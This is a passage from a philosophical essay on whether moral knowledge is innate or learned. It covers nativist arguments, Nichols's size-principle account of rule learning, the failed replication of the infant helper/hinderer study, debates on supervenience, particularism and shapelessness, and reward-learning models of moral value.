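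Dwyer thinks children's ability to distinguish moral from conventional offences supports nativism. Adults tell children off for both and seldom explain that they differ, yet children get the distinction right. Turiel and Smetana don't think the distinction is innate. In their view, children work it out from what follows each kind of offence. A child who gets hit cries and complains, and adults point to the injury. When a child turns up in pyjamas, no one is hurt, and usually only an adult objects. Children thus have more evidence to learn from than Dwyer allows. The philosopher Jesse Prinz also rejects moral nativism, which he treats in *Is Morality Innate?* as a modern relative of Hutcheson's moral sense.

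Later critics doubted that the distinction is as sharp as Turiel thought. In a 2007 study, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more people accepted this on a ship three hundred years ago, when whipping was an accepted punishment, than on a modern one. Whipping hurts as much in either century, so they were treating its wrongness as partly dependent on local rules. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that children and adults thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the host allowed it. They were treating a disgusting act as wrong regardless of local rules, although it harms nobody.

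These findings count against an innate category of moral rules that always covers harm and only harm, but they are less of a problem for a more modest nativism. Kelly and Stich's *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* discusses a proposal by Sripada and Stich that people are born with mechanisms for acquiring norms but get the norms themselves from their community.

Learning may also explain why people think some rules hold everywhere. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month. At first she may think this is true everywhere. Then she notices that people in some films call July a summer month, and the best explanation is that the season depends on where one lives. Nichols thinks children treat rules similarly. Almost everyone they meet agrees that stealing is wrong,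 so they take it to be wrong everywhere. They find less agreement about marrying one's cousin, so they conclude that the answer depends on the community. This is a sensible way to learn, but it would mislead a child in a society that unanimously accepted slavery.

### Helpers and hinderers

Nativists would have a stronger case if infants made moral assessments before they had learned much about other people. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published an experiment that seemed to show this, described in *Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019). They showed a puppet show to twelve six-month-olds and sixteen ten-month-olds. A red circle with googly eyes twice climbed halfway up a slope and slid back. On its third attempt, another shape joined it, sometimes a helper that pushed it to the top and sometimes a hinderer that pushed it to the bottom. An experimenter then offered the infant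 both shapes. All twelve younger infants reached for the helper, as did fourteen of the sixteen older ones.

The ten-month-olds, but not the six-month-olds, also looked longer when the circle later approached the hinderer, as though this surprised them. In a version where the shapes pushed an object without eyes, the infants had no clear preference, so they didn't simply like things that push upwards.

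But the circle bounced at the top of the slope after the helper's push and collided with the hinderer on the way down. Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that infants might like bouncing and dislike collisions. When Scarf's team made the circle bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues replied that in Scarf's version, the circle's eyes didn't point steadily up the slope, so infants may not have realised it was trying to climb. The basic result also proved hard to repeat. Heyes cites a 2018 count in which only 37 percent of experiments by other researchers found a preference for helpers.

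ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, then tried to settle the matter. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and had usable results from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Among those who saw a climber, about 49 percent chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. When the shapes pushed an object instead, about 56 percent chose the one that had pushed upwards, also not reliably different from chance.

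The ManyBabies study is much better evidence than the original study of 28 infants, so the hill experiment is no longer solid evidence that six-month-olds prefer those who help. The new result doesn't prove that infants never prefer helpers. The ManyBabies infants watched videos, whereas those in 2007 watched live puppets, and researchers have also reported a preference for helpers in experiments that used other stories.

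Nativists lose their most famous piece of evidence. This does not refute the theory of moral grammar, because an inborn capacity can take years to appear, as puberty does. However, the later the capacity appears, the more time children have had to learn, and the harder it is to argue that the evidence available to them was too poor to learn from.

The failure to replicate the hill experiment also weakens the evidence for learning theories. Railton cites the experiment and related studies, including a report that eight-month-olds prefer a puppet who hinders a hinderer, as evidence that infants assess how others treat third parties. His theory requires infants or children to take an interest in such things without being taught to, and the earliest evidence for this is now much weaker. The failure to replicate doesn't directly support learning either, since Railton's theory would have been compatible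 with both results.

An early preference would not have proved much about innateness anyway. Heyes argues that moral psychologists too readily treat what appears early as inborn, although infants learn extremely fast. For example, many people regard newborns' tendency to cry when they hear crying as an inborn form of empathy. But newborns cry more at recordings of their own cries than at those of other newborns, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. An inborn concern for others would not be expected to work like that. Heyes suggests that infants hear themselves cry when they are upset, and so come to connect the sound with the feeling. (She also thinks that people learn some of their specialised mental mechanisms from their culture.)

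### Learning how far a rule extends

The poverty argument is strongest where the evidence fits several rules but children all pick the same one. This happens with many everyday rules. A child who learns "don't hit" usually understands it as forbidding her to hit, not as requiring her to prevent every blow she can, even though an adult scolding someone for hitting is consistent with both. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that she needs no innate moral grammar to choose between them, because the size principle, a general principle of statistics, favors the narrower rule.

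Suppose a child wants to know which behaviour towards her brother her parents forbid. A narrow rule covers two kinds: hitting him and pushing him. A wide rule covers four: hitting him, pushing him, leaving him beside a hot stove and letting him climb a wobbly chair. She has seen three violations, and each was a case of hitting or pushing. If violations are random draws from the kinds that the rule covers, each one she saw had a probability of 1/2 under the narrow rule and 1/4 under the wide one. The likelihoods of all three are then

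narrow rule: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

wide rule: 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

The evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If she thought the two rules equally probable beforehand, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. After six such violations, the ratio would be 64 to 1. But if her parents scold her even once for leaving her brother beside the stove, she has to give up the narrow rule, because it doesn't cover this. The principle gives her a reason to start with a narrow interpretation and leaves her free to widen it.

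May illustrates the principle with a friend who picks a die at random from a set with between six and ten sides. She rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Any die in the set could produce these rolls, but they would be a remarkable coincidence with a ten-sided die. They are about 460 times as likely with a six-sided one. In a talk with the same title as the article, Nichols (2015) connected the principle with work by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum on how children learn words. A child who hears a new word three times, each time for a Dalmatian, will tend to think it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", because a word for dogs would probably have been used for other breeds too. Word learning has nothing to do with morality, so this work supports the claim that the ability is general.

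The calculation depends on how the child gets her examples. Suppose her parents accept the wide rule, but nine in ten of the violations they notice are hits and pushes, because these are much louder. Then each hit or push has a probability of 0.45 under the wide rule instead of 0.25, and three of them favour the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1. A child who ignored this would be far too confident in the narrow rule. May reports that, in recorded conversations with children, adults mostly talk about what the child should or shouldn't do. Nichols needs this sort of evidence, but it doesn't show why adults say so little about what children allow to happen.

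### The experiments on rule learning

Nichols and his colleagues gave adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked which new cases would also break it. The psychology blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) reports that when the examples involved someone whose action caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to merely failing to prevent an outcome. This matches the size principle, and because the rules were unfamiliar, participants are unlikely to have just been repeating something they had been taught. However, adults have had many years to form expectations about rules in general.

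In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule, which prohibits causing an outcome but not allowing it, from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle can't easily explain this, because with the numbers above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants must have expected an act-based rule from the start, and a nativist could say that they were born with this expectation.

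Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn to expect act-based rules. If someone draws marbles from several bags and finds that each bag contains a single colour, she will expect the next bag to be the same, and one red marble will convince her that the rest of that bag is red. She has formed an overhypothesis, a general belief about what bags are like. Similarly, people who have mostly encountered act-based rules will expect the next one to be act-based. If nine in ten of the rules a child knows are act-based, her odds for a new rule start at 9 to 1, and a single example raises them to 18 to 1. Ayars and Nichols's three studies show that adults can acquire such an expectation, which weakens the inference to an innate bias, but they don't show that children acquire it this way.

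In *Rational rules*, Nichols applies the same approach to other features of moral thinking, such as the belief that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. Mikhail builds this belief into his moral grammar. Nichols thinks children could infer it from how adults teach, because if adults point out what is forbidden, a child can reasonably assume that the rest is allowed.

The account also explains the difference between means and side effects in another way. May gives the example of a pupil who makes a classmate cry. He might do it on purpose, to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. A rule against making people cry on purpose is narrower than a rule against knowingly making them cry. If a child's examples all involve people who hurt others on purpose, she should infer the narrower rule. She could then judge Footbridge more harshly than Switch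 by applying what she has learned from everyday harms, even if she had never heard of a trolley case.

But May points out that people often wrong each other through side effects and omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Children presumably hear about some of these. A complete theory has to explain why the rules about them are wide while others are narrow, and nobody has yet shown that children's evidence differs from rule to rule in a way that would explain this.

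Nichols thinks parents mostly just tell children the rules, and it would be cruel to let them learn the rules by punishment alone. May thinks children need both instruction and experience. Adults say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions, and a child may discover that white lies are different when nobody punishes her for telling them and being told one doesn't hurt much.

Children can reason well from what adults say and still learn false moral rules. If adults object to theft only when the victim belongs to their own group, a child who follows the size principle will infer that stealing from outsiders is fine. Researchers have found that adults in experiments infer such group-bound rules from suitable examples, without needing an inborn tribal bias. Nichols's work therefore answers the nativist's question about how children arrive at their rules, but it does not establish whether those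 rules amount to moral knowledge.

### Where the concepts come from

Railton argues that the poverty of the stimulus argument also counts against nativists. To apply an innate moral rule, a child must first learn to tell harm from benefit and accident from intention, and her evidence for these distinctions is no richer than her evidence about morality. If general learning is enough for her to draw them, Railton sees little reason to think she couldn't learn moral rules the same way.

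Railton makes the same point about language. An infant could not use an innate grammar until she had picked out speech from other noise and divided it into words. Eight-month-olds can already find word boundaries by tracking which syllables tend to follow which. By twelve months, infants can tell an adult who is unable to do something from one who is unwilling. He notes that children's understanding of language, causes and other minds develops over the same period, and that progress in one seems to depend on progress in the others.

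The objection shows that a moral grammar would not be enough by itself, but it doesn't rule one out. Mikhail's structural descriptions need information about causes and purposes, which other mental systems, innate or not, could supply. A person could be born disposed to condemn injuring people on purpose and still need to learn what counts as an injury.

Nativists have a similar objection to the learning account. A child uses the size principle to choose between rules she has already thought of, so it can't explain how she came to think of them. The narrowest rule that fits the three violations she saw forbids exactly those three acts. A slightly wider one forbids hitting and pushing on weekdays. If she applied the size principle without restriction, she would settle on rules like these and never learn anything useful. Her hypothesis space, the set of rules she considers, must exclude them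 or give them low probability from the start. It must also contain rules about agents, causes and intentions, concepts that Nichols takes for granted.

Nativists add that Nichols has shown how children could learn such rules, but not that they do. Chomsky claimed that learning a grammar from the examples children get was very unlikely, not that it was logically impossible. Artificial learners may eventually help test the corresponding claim about morality, if researchers can train them on evidence like a child's.

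Much of the hypothesis space could come from outside morality. Children need the concepts of an agent, a cause and an intention to understand almost anything people do, and a preference for simple, reusable categories over ones like "hitting on weekdays" helps in every subject. Even if these are innate, they aren't a special moral faculty. The concept of wrongness is harder to explain this way. A child could know what her brother wanted, what caused his injury and what her parents would punish, and still lack the idea that she ought not to have hurt him. Nichols assumes that she has this idea and explains how she learns what it applies to. Mikhail builds it into the grammar, which explains where it comes from but not why anyone should trust it.

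## Does dependence on ordinary features make value learnable?

Nichols's child can use the size principle because her parents follow some rule and she only has to work out which one. The learning argument depends on a similar assumption about value. But its starting point, supervenience, guarantees only that acts with exactly the same ordinary features have the same value, and a learner hardly ever meets two such acts. She has to generalize from the acts she knows to acts that differ from them.

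### Verdicts without a pattern

Zog acts are the extreme case, because a separate coin toss for each possible combination of features decides whether acts with that combination are zog. Suppose that acts vary in only 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the act causes pain, whether the agent meant to do it and whether the other person agreed to it. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If the coin is fair, someone who has learned the labels of a million of them still has only an even chance of guessing the label of any of the other 48,576, because the result of one toss gives no information about another.

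Memorising the whole table instead would take her about three years if she met a new combination every minute of a sixteen-hour day. With 30 features, it would take about 3,000 years.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint from Joseph Raz, that supervenience neither explains why particular things are good or bad nor guarantees that anyone can find the explanation. Raz takes this as a reason to doubt supervenience, but it seems a better reason to doubt that supervenience makes value learnable.

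Even a simple pattern can be very hard to learn. Call an act "zig" if it has an odd number of the 20 features. Anyone who hears this rule can apply it, but a learner who adjusts a weight for each feature would not learn it. If all combinations of features are equally common, half of the acts with any given feature, such as causing pain, are zig. Even someone who knew about 19 of the 20 features could only guess whether an act was zig. Changing any one feature reverses the label, so the most similar acts have opposite labels.

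Value is therefore learnable only if acts that seem similar to the learner mostly deserve similar verdicts. Otherwise, she will draw the wrong conclusions from experience.

### Pleasure in cruelty

Moral value would be easiest to learn if features always counted the same way. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, denies that they do. Particularists hold that morality doesn't consist of general principles, and Dancy's main argument is holism, the view that a feature can be a reason for an act in one situation and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or neither, depending on the occasion.

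Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts two of Dancy's examples. If I have borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to give it back, but not if I discover she stole it. When a father has no painless way to remove a pin from his daughter's heel, the pain he causes doesn't count against removing it.

Pleasure usually makes things better, but a torturer who enjoys his cruelty seems worse than one who doesn't. Suppose pleasure alone is worth +1, cruelty alone −1, and cruelty that is enjoyed −2. A learner who knows the first two values and adds them will predict 0 for the third, which would mean that the torturer's enjoyment made up for his cruelty.

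More experience won't fix this if she has only one weight for pleasure and one for cruelty. The best compromise by squared error is 1/3 for pleasure and −5/3 for cruelty, which is still off by 2/3 in all three cases. She needs a third weight that applies when pleasure and cruelty occur together. With weights of 1 for pleasure, −1 for cruelty and −2 for the combination, she gets 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, which is correct. Pleasure now adds 1 when there is no cruelty and subtracts 1 when there is.

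Some philosophers, including Raz and Roger Crisp, deny that the same reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. They could say that innocent pleasure, rather than pleasure as such, always counts in favour. We can then give innocent pleasure +1, cruelty −1 and pleasure in cruelty −1, so that the torturer again scores −2 and every feature counts the same way wherever it occurs. This may matter to a theory of reasons, but it makes little difference to the learner. Either way, she needs three weights and has to notice that the pleasure is pleasure in cruelty.

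### Which combinations matter

Holism is a more serious problem when there are many features. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A learner who assumes that only single features and pairs matter has 210 weights to find, or 1,350 if she also allows for triples. If she allows for every combination, she has more than a million, and she is again memorising a table.

So she has to assume that most combinations make no difference of their own. Her examples can't fully justify this assumption, because they also fit a more complicated pattern that differs from the simple one only in cases she hasn't met. She may have brought the assumption from other subjects as an overhypothesis, but she must have started with some assumptions, and these will help her only if value happens to fit them.

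Holism doesn't rule this out because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is a claim about what is possible. A holist says any reason could count differently in some situation, but she can allow that some reasons count the same way in every situation that actually arises. A learner needs order mainly in the situations people get into, and there may be plenty of it there even if philosophers can always invent an exception.

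Learners can also discover that a feature doesn't matter, and each such discovery halves the number of combinations. If three of the 20 features are irrelevant, 131,072 combinations remain. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton describes much moral change as this kind of winnowing, in which people have gradually stopped treating gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation as morally relevant. He notes that such features easily become culturally relevant without being morally relevant. A learner whose examples come from a prejudiced society could therefore mistake one kind of relevance for the other.

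### Shapelessness

In 1981, John McDowell pointed out that an evaluative concept could supervene on ordinary features even if the things it applied to had nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Simon Blackburn called such concepts "shapeless".

Margaret Little gives the example of cruelty. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone sensitive or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap is not being cruel. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that the complications may never end. It can be cruel not to share chocolate with a child who badly wants some, but kind if the chocolate might rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, though, it may be kinder to share it.

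In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Debbie Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who thinks evaluative concepts are shapeless is also committed to particularism and a radical form of holism. She imagines an outsider who tries to predict how a group will apply one of its evaluative words without engaging with the group's evaluations. She doubts he could, and thinks a ready explanation is that there is no non-evaluative pattern for him to detect. If so, a child who relied only on ordinary features would be in the same position.

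In *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), Pekka Väyrynen distinguishes two claims that philosophers often conflate. The first is that the meaning of a word like "cruel" doesn't include a non-evaluative test for applying it. The second is that cruelty is "shapeless", meaning that cruel acts have no non-evaluative pattern that even a complete inquiry could find. The first claim is plausible but doesn't threaten the learning view, since the meaning of "water" doesn't include a chemical formula either, and chemists still found one. The second claim does threaten it, but Väyrynen finds no direct argument for that claim. McDowell argued only that supervenience doesn't exclude shapelessness. Kirchin argues only that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that for all we know they are not.

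Väyrynen also points out that many ordinary words would be shapeless by the same standard. No one has managed to define "horse" or "red" in other terms, and "painful" seems no easier. Yet children learn all three words, which helps the learning view by showing that people can learn a concept nobody can define. Horses look alike in ways that a child can notice but can't describe. Our inability to say what cruel acts have in common is therefore weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

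McDowell might reply that even arithmetic is like this. Croom examines McDowell's use of an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. When a pupil learns to continue a series by adding two each time, her teacher can show her only finitely many steps, and those steps also fit other rules. On McDowell's view, she can go on correctly because her training has given her the inclination to go on as other people do. Nothing outside the practice of arithmetic guarantees that she will. If he is right, morality is no worse off in this respect than arithmetic, which people learn without a faculty reserved for it. But his view also suggests that no one can learn a practice without coming to share the inclinations of its participants.

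McDowell meant shapelessness to count against views like Blackburn's, on which moral judgments express attitudes. Blackburn answered that the set of things that provoke a reaction can be shapeless too. For example, the things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people find them funny. It doesn't follow that laughter detects a further feature, funniness.

Humour also shows how someone could learn a concept of this kind. A child with a sense of humour can use her own amusement to predict what will amuse others, whereas someone who never found anything funny would be in the position of Roberts's outsider. If cruelty is like this, a moral learner must be able to feel something like the reactions of those she learns from. Railton can accept this, since he gives sympathy a central role. It would be a problem for him only if the necessary reactions were specifically moral and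 unlearned.

### Learning "right" from a few examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that moral words can't be shapeless, because people have learned them. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they begin with how much people's moral judgments depend on ordinary information. Perhaps we learn that someone broke a promise, and conclude that she acted wrongly. Then we find out that she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. Later still we hear that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first view. Their argument goes roughly like this:

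1. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples.
2. They then apply it to new acts, and they don't do so at random.
3. They could do this only if they had picked up some pattern in the examples that extends to the new acts.
4. So right acts have a pattern that one could in principle describe in non-evaluative terms.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith object only to the idea that right acts have no pattern, and they are prepared to accept holism. A broken promise can count differently in different situations and still follow a pattern.

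The argument makes shapelessness hard to believe, at least about the way people use moral words. But it can't justify the inference from supervenience to learnability. It starts from the fact that people have learned to use moral words, which is close to what the learning view is supposed to explain. It also concerns how people use the word "right", and people can use a word in an orderly way and still be wrong. People once learned the word "witch" from a few examples and applied it to new cases, probably following a pattern, but nobody they accused was a witch.

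In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy answers the charge that particularists can't explain moral learning. He accepts that people might acquire moral concepts from particular cases, but denies that those cases would have to resemble each other in ways that only a believer in principles could recognise. Smith reports in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006) that Dancy grants that knowledge of old cases enables people to judge new ones. On Dancy's view, a principle may emerge from this experience, but only as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have. After seeing how much a broken promise mattered in one case, a person will look out for broken promises in the next, without assuming that they matter there too.

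Dancy has suggested that artificial neural networks might show how this works. A network can learn to sort cases from labelled examples without being given a rule. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* tests the suggestion with simple networks that classify moral cases, and finds it doubtful that they support Dancy's kind of particularism. One difficulty is that similarity comes in degrees. When people argue from one case to another, they say the cases are alike in some respects and to some extent, and short moral standards may be attempts to name those respects.

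Dancy's position is closer to that of Jackson, Pettit and Smith than it looks. If a network classifies new cases correctly, and not by luck, the cases must have some regularity that it has learned. Whether this regularity counts as a principle depends on how short and usable a principle has to be. The learning view is compatible with either answer, since it is only the claim that people can learn to recognise right and wrong.

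Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument doesn't mention learning. It starts from the claim that a word applies to things because of how those things are, which Peter Tsu discusses in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013). This seems to imply that all right acts must be alike in some way, or nothing about them would make the word "right" apply. But each act could be right because of how it is, even if they are not all right for the same reason. Tsu concludes that the argument is not compelling and that shapelessness has not been ruled out.

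### The burning cat

Even if moral value has a pattern that people can find, a learner may be dealing only with the features value depends on and not with value itself. Gilbert Harman introduced the burning cat in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) to argue that value itself plays no part in what people observe. He compared the passer-by with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We have to suppose that there really was a proton to explain why the physicist saw a trail, but we can explain why the passer-by thinks the youths are doing wrong just from what they are doing and the moral outlook she grew up with. Supposing that they really are doing wrong seems to add nothing to that explanation.

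Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people often explain events by moral facts. One of his examples concerns Selim Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to help rescue the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. The historian Bernard DeVoto explained Woodworth's failure by saying, in effect, that he was no good. Harman could answer that more specific traits caused the failure and that the moral verdict only sums them up. Sturgeon therefore proposed a general test, which asks whether the passer-by would still have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong.

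It seems that if the act had not been wrong, the passer-by would not have condemned the youths, because they would have been doing something else, perhaps burning a toy cat. So the act's wrongness seems to make a difference to what she thinks. Harman can object that this assumes that burning a live cat for fun is wrong, which a sceptic doubts. Sturgeon replies that the physicist makes assumptions too. She believes that there would have been no trail without a proton only because she accepts a theory about what protons do.

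This is a fair reply, but passing the test doesn't prove that wrongness explains anything. If lightning sets fire to a tree, there would have been no fire without the thunder, because there would have been no lightning. But the thunder didn't start the fire. Similarly, the cat's agony might be the explanation, and wrongness only a result of it.

However, not every feature that supervenes on ordinary ones passes the test. Suppose that burning the cat was zog. If it had not been zog, it might have differed only in some trivial way, such as the length of the cat's tail, and the passer-by would have reacted in the same way. She would have reacted differently if the act had not been wrong, because an act has to be very different from burning a cat for fun not to be wrong. So if her moral outlook is roughly correct, her reactions track wrongness but not zogness.

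Railton, who holds that moral inquiry is continuous with empirical inquiry, sides with Sturgeon. If wrongness consists in natural facts, someone who deals with those facts is dealing with wrongness, but if it is a further feature that merely depends on them, she deals with it indirectly at best. She could learn to recognise wrongness in either case, provided that it has a pattern and something corrects her mistakes. Harman's argument mainly casts doubt on the idea that wrongness itself corrects her.

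### Supervenience as a rule of consistency

The objections so far grant that value supervenes on ordinary features. R. M. Hare, who gave ethical supervenience its name, instead understood it as a rule for making moral judgments, under which anyone who calls one act right and another wrong while believing them alike in every other respect has made a mistake. The rule could bind people even if there were no moral facts. This suited Hare's view that moral judgments prescribe what to do and don't describe a special kind of fact.

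According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare justified the rule by arguing that we use moral talk partly to teach other people our standards, which they can learn from us only if they can see a pattern in our verdicts. Hare thus infers from people's need to teach and learn standards that their judgments have to respect supervenience, whereas the learning argument infers from supervenience that people can learn about value.

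Others who think that moral judgments express attitudes or plans have given similar explanations. Blackburn argues that moral attitudes are supposed to guide decisions and could hardly do so if they varied between identical cases. Allan Gibbard appeals to the consistency we expect of someone's plans. Critics such as Nick Zangwill and Sturgeon reply that consistency may be useful without being part of what moral words mean. They add that guiding decisions and making plans require consistency only about situations much like actual ones, whereas supervenience covers every possible situation. This is a problem for a full explanation of supervenience, but it shouldn't trouble a learner, who can manage with consistency about the sorts of situations she might face.

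Blackburn also used supervenience against people who believe in moral facts. Suppose someone breaks a promise and, by doing so, makes people as happy as possible. The meaning of "wrong" doesn't settle whether she acted wrongly, so we can think either without misusing the word. But we can't think that she acted wrongly while someone exactly like her, who did exactly the same, did not. If "wrong" just names a feature of acts, it is puzzling that its meaning allows either verdict but forbids different verdicts on the two acts. A naturalist can reply that the meaning of "wrong" implies that wrongness is some natural feature, but not which one. We would then have to learn which one from experience, as the learning view says.

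If Hare or Blackburn is right, much of the learning view still holds. A child can still learn her parents' standards, and the rule of consistency will help her apply them. If she condemns her brother for hitting her but excuses herself for hitting him in the same way, she has to find a relevant difference or change one of her verdicts. Henry Sidgwick valued this rule as a check on special pleading. In the interview, Railton says pragmatists and others who aren't realists could accept much of what he says about moral practice.

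But consistency doesn't tell her which verdict to change. A child who approved of all hitting, even when she was the one hit, would be consistent. On this account, the last step of the argument, that people can learn moral value, has to be reinterpreted. The child learns standards, but she can learn which ones are correct only if it makes sense to call standards correct. Blackburn later tried to show that it does. He started with attitudes and sought to "earn the right" to speak of moral truth.

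### Doubts about the premise

Sturgeon worries instead that people on different sides of the debate can't all accept the same version of supervenience. He believes moral features supervene on natural ones, but only because he is a naturalist. Someone who thinks gods or souls matter morally has no reason to agree. We could say instead that moral features supervene on non-evaluative ones, but this excludes the view that goodness just is pleasantness. If that view is correct, pleasantness is an evaluative feature, and perhaps two situations could differ in pleasantness, and therefore in goodness, without differing in any non-evaluative feature.

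This is not much of a problem for Railton, who is also a naturalist, but it shows that the premise is not neutral. Learners may also be unable to detect the features that value depends on. Suppose that killing is wrong only when the victim has a soul, and that having a soul makes no difference to how a creature looks, feels or behaves. Wrongness would still supervene on the complete list of non-evaluative features, but nobody could learn from experience which killings were wrong. The learning argument therefore requires value to depend on features that people can observe or infer, such as pain. Most people probably believe that it does, at least largely, but supervenience doesn't imply it.

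Gideon Rosen accepts supervenience only in a weaker form. He thinks the basic moral principles are necessary in the sense that they would stay the same if some ordinary fact were different, but that they do differ in some very remote possibilities. This doesn't affect everyday moral thinking. A child wondering whether it would have been wrong to pinch her brother can hold the principles fixed and apply what she learned from hitting him.

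James Dreier objects that Rosen makes moral goodness too much a matter of luck. On Rosen's view, there may be a possible world exactly like ours in all ordinary respects where a parent's love for her child is evil. It is hard to believe that parents are merely lucky not to live in that world. A similar problem arises for knowledge. If experiences and beliefs are among the ordinary facts, the parent in that world has the same experiences and moral beliefs as the parent in ours. Only one of them is right, and neither could tell from her experiences which one she is.

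Anandi Hattiangadi argues more directly against strong supervenience. We can conceive of a world like ours where utilitarianism is true, and another where Kant's theory is true. What we can conceive of is usually possible, so perhaps both worlds are possible. Alison Hills argues similarly that people can imagine a well-meant lie being permissible and can also imagine it being wrong. She suggests that if they find it harder to imagine Hitler as a moral paragon, this may be only because they don't want to.

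The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Hattiangadi with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can imagine its atoms having 100 protons, or 110. But she doesn't conclude that one plutonium atom could have 100 and another 110, because she knows they must all have the same number. Similarly, a person may be unsure whether utilitarianism is true and still be sure that it couldn't be true in one world and false in another exactly like it.

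This is a good defence of supervenience, but it also shows how little supervenience helps a learner. Someone can know that all plutonium atoms have the same number of protons without knowing what that number is.

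## Can the signals that teach reward also teach moral value?

A moral learner needs something to correct her wrong guesses, as a measurement would correct a chemist who misremembered how many protons a plutonium atom has. In reward learning, the correction comes from r, the reward in the prediction-error rule, which the learner's body provides. A burn hurts and food satisfies hunger, whatever the learner expected. The body provides no similar number for how right or wrong an act was.

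The rule works with any number, though. Suppose a girl takes her brother's toy while nobody else is in the room. She enjoys it (+5), and nobody praises or blames her (0). Losing the toy is worth −8 to her brother, and she feels a quarter of his misery (−2). She also believes that taking other people's things is wrong, and she feels guilty (−6). If this happened often enough, a learner would come to value taking toys at +5 if she registered only her own enjoyment, 0 if she registered only approval, −2 if she registered only her share of her brother's misery, and −6 if she registered only guilt.

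Real children presumably register all four signals. The total is −3, so the girl would learn to leave the toy alone. With half as much guilt, the total would be 0 and she wouldn't mind either way. The rule doesn't determine how much each signal should count, and it would work just as well in a child who felt neither guilt nor sympathy.

### One's own gain and loss

A learner guided only by her own gains and losses learns prudence, which often looks like morality. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is £10, and people accept an offer of £1 20% of the time, £3 70% of the time, £4 90% of the time and £5 always. On average, offering £1 then earns the proposer £1.80, offering £3 earns her £4.90, offering £4 earns her £5.40 and offering £5 earns her £5. A proposer who cares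 only about profit will therefore settle on £4, which looks almost fair. If the other player can no longer refuse, the same proposer will soon learn to offer nothing.

The philosopher Julia Haas uses the Ultimatum Game in "Moral Gridworlds" (2020), a proposal for modelling moral cognition with reward learning. A gridworld is a simulated environment in which an agent moves from square to square and learns from the rewards it finds. In Haas's example, the agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, and people's behaviour in the game is the benchmark. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* links the proposal to her view that minds are evaluative by nature. If the evidence supports that view, philosophers have reason to reconsider whether artificial agents could have moral cognition.

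Researchers choose the rewards in a gridworld, so they can test which ones lead to behaviour like ours, but this freedom also limits what a success would mean. If they reward the agent for fair splits, they have already decided that fairness is worth something. If they reward it only for profit, it will be fair only as long as fairness is profitable. Haas acknowledges that the game can track fairness without explaining how fairness works. An agent that matched people's choices would be a good model of how people treat fairness, but someone could accept that model and still think people care too much or too little about fairness.

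### Other people's approval

Approval teaches a child the standards of the people around her. Those standards are often good, and a scolding can teach her not to hit long before she could work out for herself why hitting is wrong. But a child in a slave-owning household might have been praised for ordering slaves about and scolded for eating with them, which would have taught her contempt for them. Approval also stops working when nobody is watching, as when the girl takes the toy.

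Even when adults have good standards, their reactions depend on more than harm. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* reports two studies, each with 40 people, that used choices between a larger profit with more electric shocks for someone else and a smaller profit with fewer. Blame and praise depended on what people inferred about the chooser's character as well as on the consequences. A child can learn from such reactions that motives matter, but they can also mislead her, because adults may scold a child with a reputation for spite more harshly for an accident than they scold her charming brother for a deliberate kick.

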